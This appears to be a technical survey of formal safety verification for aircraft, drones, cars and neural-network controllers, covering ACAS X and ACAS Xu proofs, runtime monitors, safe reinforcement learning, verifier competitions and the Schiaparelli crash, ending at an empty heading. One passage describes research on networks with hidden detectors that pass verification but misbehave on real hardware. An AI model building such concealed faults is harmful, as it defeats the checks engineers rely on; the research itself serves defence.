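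ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores computed in advance. The designers modelled an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one to avoid disturbing pilots needlessly. *Dynamic programming* then works backwards and scores each advisory by the average result of the states it may lead to. The table covers 648 billion combinations of relative altitude, vertical speeds, distance, closing speed, angle and previous advisory. In flight, the system interpolates between entries and, with some extra rules, picks the advisory with the best score.

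No engineer wrote the individual decisions in this table, and it is far too large for a direct proof. Jeannin and colleagues instead proved, for each type of advisory, a region of positions and speeds in which following it prevents a near collision. (Neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a version for drones, need different methods.)

One advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. Starting from level flight, the slowest permitted response takes 3.1 seconds to reach it and gains 39 feet in that time. The aircraft has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. Every other permitted response keeps the aircraft higher. The advisory is therefore safe against an intruder flying level at the original altitude if the intruder needs more than 5.6 seconds to come within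 500 feet horizontally.

A later version of the proof allows for the pilot's reaction time, normally five seconds. If the pilot flies level during that time, the time needed to end up 100 feet above the intruder rises to 10.6 seconds. But the model lets the pilot manoeuvre freely before responding, usually at up to g/2. A pilot who pushed the aircraft down that hard for five seconds would need about 45 seconds in all to reach the same position. The time needed therefore depends far more on the assumption about pilot behaviour than on the strength of the climb.

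The first form of each region refers to every future moment, which makes it convenient for the proof but slow to compute. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived equivalent inequalities in terms of current positions and speeds, and proved the equivalence in KeYmaera X. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which derives such regions automatically, the original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction.

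In the theorem, the system may issue any advisory that passes the region test or keep the current one. It can always keep the current advisory, because one that has passed the test is safe to follow forever. The theorem would still hold if a neural network proposed the advisories and software rejected those that failed the test.

### Counterexamples in the table

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the actual table with the proved regions. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another available advisory passed.

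The first comparison produced about 15 billion counterexamples. The designers of ACAS X considered many of them false alarms, since the system often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. The researchers therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. This reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Even the higher figure is only about 0.14% of the table.

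In one counterexample to the first test, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing head-on at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the other aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. If neither changes course, they pass after 20 seconds with the climbing aircraft about 560 feet above the intruder. But ACAS X advises the pilot of the climbing aircraft not to climb. A pilot who levels off at g/4 ends up about 32 feet below the intruder, unless a later advisory corrects the first. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulation and was already changing it.

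In another case, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster, and ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. Later advice cannot correct this, because even the strongest descent ACAS X can then order, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to escape the intruder. An immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

The conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so a failed test does not prove that a collision will follow. The comparison also did not prove the whole system safe, because it checked the stored entries but not the interpolated values between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft. The model also assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes this assumption by treating the encounter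 as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

### NASA's proofs for drones

NASA's DAIDALUS software (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) helps the remote pilot of a drone keep away from other aircraft. It uses both aircraft's positions and velocities to predict whether they will lose a required separation, and calculates which headings, speeds and climb rates would cause that. NASA researchers proved its core algorithms correct in PVS, another theorem prover. Those proofs cover only the mathematics, so the researchers also had to check the program code against it.

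Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used PVS to verify the Simplex architecture itself. An engineer who applies their general theorem to a particular drone has to prove three things:

1. At the start, the drone is safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the drone is in a state that the backup can handle.
2. While the untrusted controller is flying, the drone stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the drone is in a state that the backup can handle.
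3. From any such state, the backup keeps the drone safe for as long as it runs.

The untrusted controller can be a black box, although the examples do assume limits on its speed. The theorem also takes account of the fact that a monitor checks only at intervals. In one example, two drones fly towards each other, and the backup makes one of them accelerate sideways at A until they are a distance D apart. This takes √(2D/A) seconds. If neither drone flies faster than V and the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, the backup must take over while the gap is still more than

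D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D = 50 m, A = 4 m/s², V = 20 m/s and checks every second, the gap must exceed 290 m. Checking twice as often reduces this distance by only 20 m, because the sideways move takes five seconds. In another example, where one drone follows another, the researchers discovered only while attempting the proof that the checking interval had to be limited.

Slagel and colleagues provide the additional proof needed to return control to the untrusted controller. Their physics models deliberately omit wind and errors in measured position, so a developer would have to add both before relying on the distances.

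### Checking that reality still fits the proof

ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed for KeYmaera X, turns the proved model into formulas that software can evaluate in flight to check whether the proof's assumptions still hold. It can produce two monitors. The *controller monitor* checks whether the proved rule permits a proposed command, and the *model monitor* checks whether the equations allow the motion measured since the last decision.

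Suppose the descending aircraft starts a full pull-up at 127 m and 50 m/s. The model predicts a sink rate of 40.2 m/s one second later. If ice has cut the available deceleration to 8 m/s², the instruments show 42 m/s, and the model monitor reports a mismatch. The aircraft is now at 81 m and needs 110 m to stop its descent, so the warning is correct but too late. Even if full deceleration returned immediately, the aircraft would need 90 m. The guarantee therefore returns only if the motion matches the model again and the aircraft is still inside the safe set.

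The controller monitor acts earlier, before a command reaches the actuators. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that software can then replace a wrong command with a fallback, so the violation has no physical effect. This does not work for physical disturbances such as a gust or a layer of ice, which software cannot discard.

| Monitor | What triggers it | What is guaranteed afterwards |
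|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The aircraft nears the last state that the backup can handle | The backup keeps it safe, if the physics model is accurate |
| ModelPlex controller monitor | The proved rule forbids the proposed command | The fallback command keeps it safe, if the physics model is accurate |
| ModelPlex model monitor | The measured motion does not fit the equations | Nothing, although a fallback may still help |

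Measurements never match a prediction exactly, so a practical model monitor needs a tolerance, and the proof has to cover every deviation within it. The 156 m margin already allows for a deceleration as low as 8 m/s², so the monitor would need to report only pull-ups weaker than that. The icy pull-up would be safe and would not trigger an alarm.

The formulas also use exact real numbers, but flight computers round them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that generates machine code from the verified model, together with a proof that the code preserves the model's guarantee.

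### Learning only from permitted actions

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. The controller normally has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is unacceptable on a real vehicle. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use the two ModelPlex monitors to restrict these trials. While the model monitor finds no mismatch, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. They prove that the learner then stays safe during training with any learning algorithm, if the model is accurate.

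This was tested in a small simulation of one car following another. After 100,000 training steps, the learned controller was run from 12,848 starting positions. The restricted version never crashed, while an unrestricted one crashed from 10,492 of them. But the restricted version followed the lead car steadily from only 473 positions and fell too far behind from the other 12,375. The unrestricted version followed steadily from even fewer, 72. The proof ruled out crashes but didn't make the controller good at following, because a car that brakes constantly also satisfies a rule against collisions.

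When the model monitor reports a mismatch, the safety theorem no longer applies and the learner may take any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that if the model is wrong, the actions it labels safe are no longer justified. In a second experiment, they randomly moved the cars two units closer together on 5% of steps. After 100,000 training steps, the restricted version crashed from 5 starting positions, compared with 10,561 for the unrestricted version.

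They also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model. With disturbances on half the steps, crashes fell from 41 to 34, a small difference in a simple simulation. If an aircraft near the ground stops behaving as the model predicts, a full pull-up would still be a better response than an experiment, even without a proof that it will succeed.

### A safe distance between cars

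On a road, safety also depends on other drivers. A car boxed in on all sides cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore set the more modest goal that an automated car should never cause an accident. The researchers work at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. Their method, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas.

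For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at B, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b, the least it can be relied on to achieve. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

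With both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²,

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 m.

If the gap becomes smaller than d, the rear car must start braking at b or more within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is again by induction. Each time the gap becomes too small, this response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car, and no collision happens before then. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the general idea as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that software can check.

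RSS can also limit a learned driving policy. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the braking RSS requires as the backup controller in a Simplex system, and uses the RSS distance formula to determine when to switch to it.

If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car still has dry road, the third term doubles to 240.3 m and the safe distance rises to about 199 m. A car that kept to 79 m would hit the stationary front car at about 22 m/s, even though its software had followed the rule. The formula is still correct, but the value of b used in it was wrong for ice.

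### Objections to the distance rule

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an Intel-funded study, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a flaw in the formula itself. The formula compares where the two cars stop, which is not enough if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops sooner. But the rear car gains 1.9 m on the front car during the response time and the first moments of braking, so they collide if they start any closer than that. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, but the stated result omitted that condition. Koopman and colleagues correct this by also calculating the distance between the cars when their speeds are equal.

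Koopman and colleagues are more concerned about the choice of parameters. Braking depends on tyres, brake temperature, slope, curves and the road surface under each wheel. The front car may be driving in clear tyre tracks while the one behind is on ice. The front car may also stop faster than any brakes allow, for example by hitting a fallen boulder. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate safe distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard each car is assumed to brake. No single value works, because a distance long enough to be safe on ice would make the car useless in summer.

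Caution also has practical drawbacks. If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the 79 m in the example would become 135 m. Even 79 m is longer than the common two-second gap, which is 60 m at that speed, so other drivers may pull into the space. The automated car then has to brake to restore its distance, although under RSS the other driver is responsible for a reckless cut-in.

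Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and say that regulators should set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. This would give every manufacturer the same assumptions and make clear who is responsible when a driver violates them. Regulation would not prevent a collision if the car ahead brakes harder than the rules assume.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as flat dry motorway or a hill with patches of ice. Each has its own braking limits and its own proved safe following distance. For a front car that brakes at 0.7 to 1 g and a rear car that brakes at no less than 0.6 g, the distance at 25 m/s is 40.5 m. The proof holds within each small domain, but it is uncertain whether the car has selected the right one.

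They admit that this may look like just moving the uncertainty, but argue that it becomes easier to manage because the car can use the temperature, maps and reports from other vehicles to choose a domain. On a freezing night, it could switch to an ice setting before a bridge without having detected any ice. It could also test its brakes from time to time, although they say this needs much more work. If a neural network estimates the grip from camera images, the proved distance is only as reliable as that estimate.

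## Proving properties of a neural network

A neural network is a program, so engineers can try to prove things about it, but it has thousands or millions of coefficients instead of a one-line rule. A *verifier* takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It proves the claim for every input in the range, finds a *counterexample* (an input for which the claim is false) or stops without an answer. A proof covers cases that no test would reach, but it applies only to the controller, and usually to the network's mathematics rather than the program that runs on board.

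### A network with two neurons

Many networks consist of *ReLU* neurons, which compute relu(z) = max(0, z). A positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Take the network

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x from −1 to 1,

and the claim that y never exceeds 1. The claim is true, because y is just the absolute value of x.

The method that needs the least computation, *interval bounds*, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although they share the input x and can never both be 1.

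Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. So y is at most 1 over the whole range.

*Linear bound propagation* instead keeps track of x by bounding each neuron's output between straight lines. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, relu(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining the ends of its graph over that range. In this example, relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1 without any splitting.

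Bounding neurons with straight lines does not always give a network's exact maximum. The network y = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5) peaks at 0.5 on the same range. To bound y from above, the verifier needs a line below the second neuron, which can be k(x − 0.5) for any k between 0 and 1. Setting k = 0 gives y ≤ 1, and the best choice, k = 0.25, gives y ≤ 0.75, which is still above the true maximum. If the verifier also splits the range at x = 0, the upper bound is 0 for x below 0 and, with k = 0.5, exactly 0.5 for x above 0.

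### Why the cost can grow exponentially

In *branch and bound*, the verifier computes bounds. Where they are too loose, it splits the input range, or splits a neuron into its two cases, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It repeats this as needed, and usually also tests individual inputs, since a single counterexample disproves the property.

*Constraint solving* searches for an input that breaks the claim. Each neuron has two cases: either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z ≥ 0 and the output is z. Once a case is fixed for every neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard solvers handle quickly. The first network above has four combinations of cases. If both neurons are in the same case, x must be 0, so y is 0. In the other two combinations, y is x or −x, neither of which can exceed 1. No combination contains a counterexample, so the claim holds.

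With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds rule out most of them by showing that a neuron stays in one case throughout the range, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, a class that also contains many logic puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that each encode a logical formula as a ReLU network. The network can reach a certain output only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve all such formulas fast.

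### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, advises turns using a table that is too big for current aircraft computers. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even when thinned out by a factor of about 180, it exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

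Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the new advisory. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 coefficients, so all 45 fit into less than 3 MB.

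Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex to check these networks. It begins with the linear constraints and ignores the ReLUs, then repairs neurons whose input and output don't satisfy the ReLU function. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It could often finish a check by splitting only about a tenth of the neurons. The table gives their results for ten properties, with running times summed over the networks.

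| Property checked by Katz and colleagues | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
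| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

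The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the specification. The false property about "weak left", however, revealed a real error in the network. Its output did not match the lookup table, and its developers planned to retrain it.

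These problems are now a standard test. Ladner and colleagues include 186 of them and allow a tool up to 116 seconds for each, a limit set by dividing six hours equally among them. The original runs took from seconds to days, but those are measured times and the 116 seconds is only a maximum. The hardware has also improved, since most tools now use a graphics processor.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

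Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. The table shows the range of networks.

| Networks in Ladner and colleagues | Coefficients | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
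| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, which classify small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

A network can appear in the competition even if the tools can't verify it in general. The claims about large networks mostly concern *local robustness*, meaning that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly, and their problems allow brightness changes of at most 1/255 of the full scale. Claims about a wide range of operating conditions, as in ACAS Xu, still concern small networks with few inputs.

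The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and adjusts the slopes of its lines as in the example above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. A deliberately simple tool solved 1,551, so nearly half of the problems were fairly easy.

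Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 robustness claims. It ran out of time on 5% of the claims overall and 14% of those for one network.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it does not, but verifiers are large programs and have bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94 and Agate gave 955. These figures overstate the number of false proofs because they include missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer partly blames its total on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

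When two tools disagree, the organisers run the claimed counterexample through the network. If the counterexample is real, any tool that reported a proof was wrong. This check misses a false proof when no tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and sometimes reports a claim as proved if it finds none. Its developer says these results are unsound, yet the organisers counted only two of its answers as incorrect, so a low error count is weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

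The logical formulas help here because their correct answers are known in advance. Another set of problems contains planted counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check, so that users would no longer have to trust the whole verifier.

### Correct advice that still leads to a collision

The property in the third row of the ACAS Xu table is that the networks advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead. This doesn't guarantee that the turn comes early enough. Suppose two aircraft are 2,000 ft apart, flying head-on at 200 ft/s each. A strong turn moves the drone only about 130 ft sideways in the five seconds before they meet, far less than the 500 ft needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. The network may also change its advice every second, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the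 whole encounter will be safe.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and the moving aircraft together. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small sets by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
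2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn the drone was making.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point. Keep only the states for which they would have advised that turn.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no earlier states remain, that set of collisions is unreachable. If the path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where encounters begin, the rounded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If no collision followed, they made the grid finer and tried again.

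They started with about 1.3 million sets and usually found a real failure within a minute. In one encounter, the drone was slow and the intruder fast, and the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the turn came too late. In another, the drone was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

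Random simulation is poor at finding near collisions. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the vertical separation shrank over time, and found an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch. None of the near collisions in 100 batches involved a drone faster than 343 ft/s, whereas the backward search found one with a drone at 964 ft/s.

Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so an operator would have to install the rounding step to benefit from it. The analysis also tests for collisions only once a second. At these speeds, an aircraft meeting a fast intruder head-on could cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone between two tests. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

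### Tools for the closed loop

Most closed-loop tools work forwards in time. They start with a set of possible states, bound the network's commands over that set, and use the physics model to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. They repeat this at every control step and check that no set contains an unsafe state. Each step usually adds some states that the plant can't reach. If this made the set 5% wider every second, it would be almost 19 times as wide after a minute, and it could include a collision that can't happen.

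According to Bak and Tran, this is why forward tools had verified ACAS Xu only for small sets of starting states by 2022. An analysis of a simpler system with fixed speeds took 227 processor-hours, though it could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay. With the same speeds but ideal sensors and pilots, the backward method took one minute on a large server.

CORA and NNV, two of the tools in the 2026 competition, can analyse closed loops as well as networks alone. The competition also includes some closed-loop problems, which avoid the long chain of steps by combining the controller, the equations of motion and a learned safety function into one large network. The verifier then proves that every state in the safe region is within the limits and that no step leads out of the region, much like the loop invariant for the descending aircraft. These problems have only two to six state variables.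 In one, a small network replaces the flight equations of a quadrotor drone, so the proof applies to that approximation and not to the equations themselves.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

A *safety net* corrects a network's errors instead of proving that it has none. According to Christensen and colleagues, its inventors first applied it to ACAS Xu. They divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that the network's advice agreed with the table everywhere in each box. If the verifiers could not confirm this for a box, the system stored the table's entries for it. In flight, software uses the stored entries if the current input falls in one of those boxes, and the network otherwise. The first study covered only one pair of speeds and aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. The stored entries took up less than 0.2 MB, compared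 with at least 122 MB for the networks.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues tested the method on simplified, open-source versions of the collision avoidance tables. They ran the networks on every entry, about 2.2 million for horizontal advice and 36 million for vertical advice, and stored the entries that a network got wrong. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake but is appropriate here because the network only has to reproduce a known table.

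Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best, reproducing at least 97% of the entries. For horizontal advice, this leaves at most about 65,000 entries to store. The whole system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. The horizontal networks made proportionally more errors. Christensen and colleagues suspect the cause is the jump in angle between −180 and 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran had linked to a collision. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

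The 2026 guarantee is narrower than the original because it covers only the table's grid points, whereas the original covered every input inside each box. The horizontal table has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart on average, so most real measurements fall between them. The guarantee covers the network's advice for these measurements only if software first rounds each one to the nearest grid point.

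A safety net also preserves any mistakes in the table. Jeannin and colleagues found many states in which the ACAS X table gave questionable advice, and a perfect copy would give the same advice. The method therefore suits problems with few inputs and a complete, trusted table of answers. No such table exists for camera images, and the method may be hard to apply even to the full collision avoidance standards, whose tables are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study.

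### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but many networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. In this format, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. As a result, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. A neuron adds up many products, and parallel hardware may change the order of addition from one run to the next, which can change the result.

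Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier's bounds can be correct for a network computed exactly but fail when the network runs on a real computer. For example, a verifier that uses interval bounds and calculates (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 correctly reports that the exact result is 1. If the flight computer instead calculates (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, rounding can give 0, which is outside the proved bounds. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't prevent this, because the verifier analysed a different order of operations.

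They also showed how an attacker could exploit this by building networks with a hidden detector, a few neurons whose output depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network behaves well in exact arithmetic but changes its answers on the target computer. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore verify a trained network it bought and still miss a deliberate fault.

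Accidental failures seem much rarer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that other researchers had proved correct for exact arithmetic. The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by a margin m, and

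m > Lε,

then no change of size ε or less can alter the answer. With a margin of 2 and L = 5, for example, the answer is safe from any change smaller than 0.4.

For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search of ordinary images found none at the usual values of ε, between 0.14 and 0.3. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors become large. The altered network still classified 98.3% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. A similar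 change to another network, using four million, produced 370 false certificates.

Murray's remedy is a stricter test. In outline, it is

m > Lε + D,

where D limits how much rounding can alter the margin for any input within ε. A second condition ensures that no number becomes too large for the format. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per input. It approves fewer inputs than the old one, but the loss was small except for one set of colour images, where measuring the network's actual rounding before deployment recovered most of it.

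The method assumes that the computer follows the standard rounding rules. Murray checked the theory in a theorem prover, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a correctness proof. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as another option because it lets engineers bound the deployed network's rounding error in advance.

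## Checking sensor data and visual estimates for physical plausibility

A safety filter, a proved braking rule and a verified network all act on an estimate of the vehicle's state. If the estimate is wrong, each can work as designed and still take the vehicle past its limit. Engineers therefore check incoming data against what physics allows before a controller uses it. Such a check can accept a false reading or reject a true one, and both errors have led to spacecraft crashes.

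### The gate in a navigation filter

Many aircraft and spacecraft combine their sensors in a *Kalman filter*, a program that alternates between two steps. It uses the physics model to predict the next reading, then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. It also tracks its own uncertainty. Before each correction, a *gate* tests the reading, and the filter discards it if

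(z − ẑ)² / S > γ.

Here z is the measured value, ẑ is the predicted value and γ is the threshold. S is the filter's predicted variance for z − ẑ. If the prediction error and the sensor noise are independent, S is the sum of their variances.

Suppose the predicted altitude and the altimeter reading have standard deviations of 80 m and 60 m. Then S is 6,400 + 3,600 = 10,000 m², a standard deviation of 100 m. A reading 3,000 m above the prediction is 30 standard deviations away, so the ratio is 30² = 900. With γ = 9, or three standard deviations, the filter rejects the reading. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this threshold also discards about one good reading in 370, which does little harm when the next one arrives a moment later.

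The gate depends on S as much as on the sensor. If this computed variance is too small, the filter rejects good readings. Without them, its prediction drifts further from the truth, so it rejects later good readings too. NASA lists an accurate estimate of this uncertainty among its best practices for navigation filters, partly because it helps a filter discard the right measurements.

Delays can have the same effect. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* describes camera-based systems as particularly prone to delays because processing an image takes time. If the descending aircraft sinks at 50 m/s and its height readings arrive half a second late, each reading is 25 m too high. If the expected standard deviation is 5 m, the gate rejects all of them, although the sensor is working.

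### A negative altitude on Mars

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the official inquiry report, traces the crash to the moment the parachute opened. The lander swung so fast that its gyroscope reached the top of its measuring range and raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer, and the computed orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees. At an illustrative rate of 150 degrees per second, an error of that size takes 1.1 seconds to build up, while 15 milliseconds would produce an error of about 2 degrees.

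The error became dangerous when the radar altimeter came on. The radar, which was working properly, measured distance along the lander's own axis, and the software used the computed tilt to convert this to height. In simplified form, a distance of 4,000 m and a tilt of 165 degrees give a height of 4,000 × cos 165°, or about −3,860 m.

The lander's software did check the radar data against the motion computed from the inertial sensors, and the check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had expected a mismatch only from a faulty radar. Since the lander could not land without radar, they designed the software to use the radar data anyway once a time limit passed. The software had no check on the orientation or the sign of the altitude.

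The software then released the parachute and started the thrusters. It was programmed to stop them once the lander's energy fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, that energy is ½v² + gh. With Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s² and a computed height of −3,700 m, gh is about −13,700 J, while a speed of 70 m/s adds only 2,450 J, so the total is negative. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

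The inquiry recommended simple checks. For example, altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The radar echoes also showed that the lander could not be almost upside down. In *Schiaparelli Incident Investigation*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2016) noted that designers can either make a negative altitude impossible or detect it and respond. Replacing negative values with zero would not have saved Schiaparelli, because an altitude of zero also means that the lander has reached the ground. The lander needed another way to land, and the inquiry suggests that the software could have used the radar to work out which way was up.

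### A true altitude rejected above the Moon

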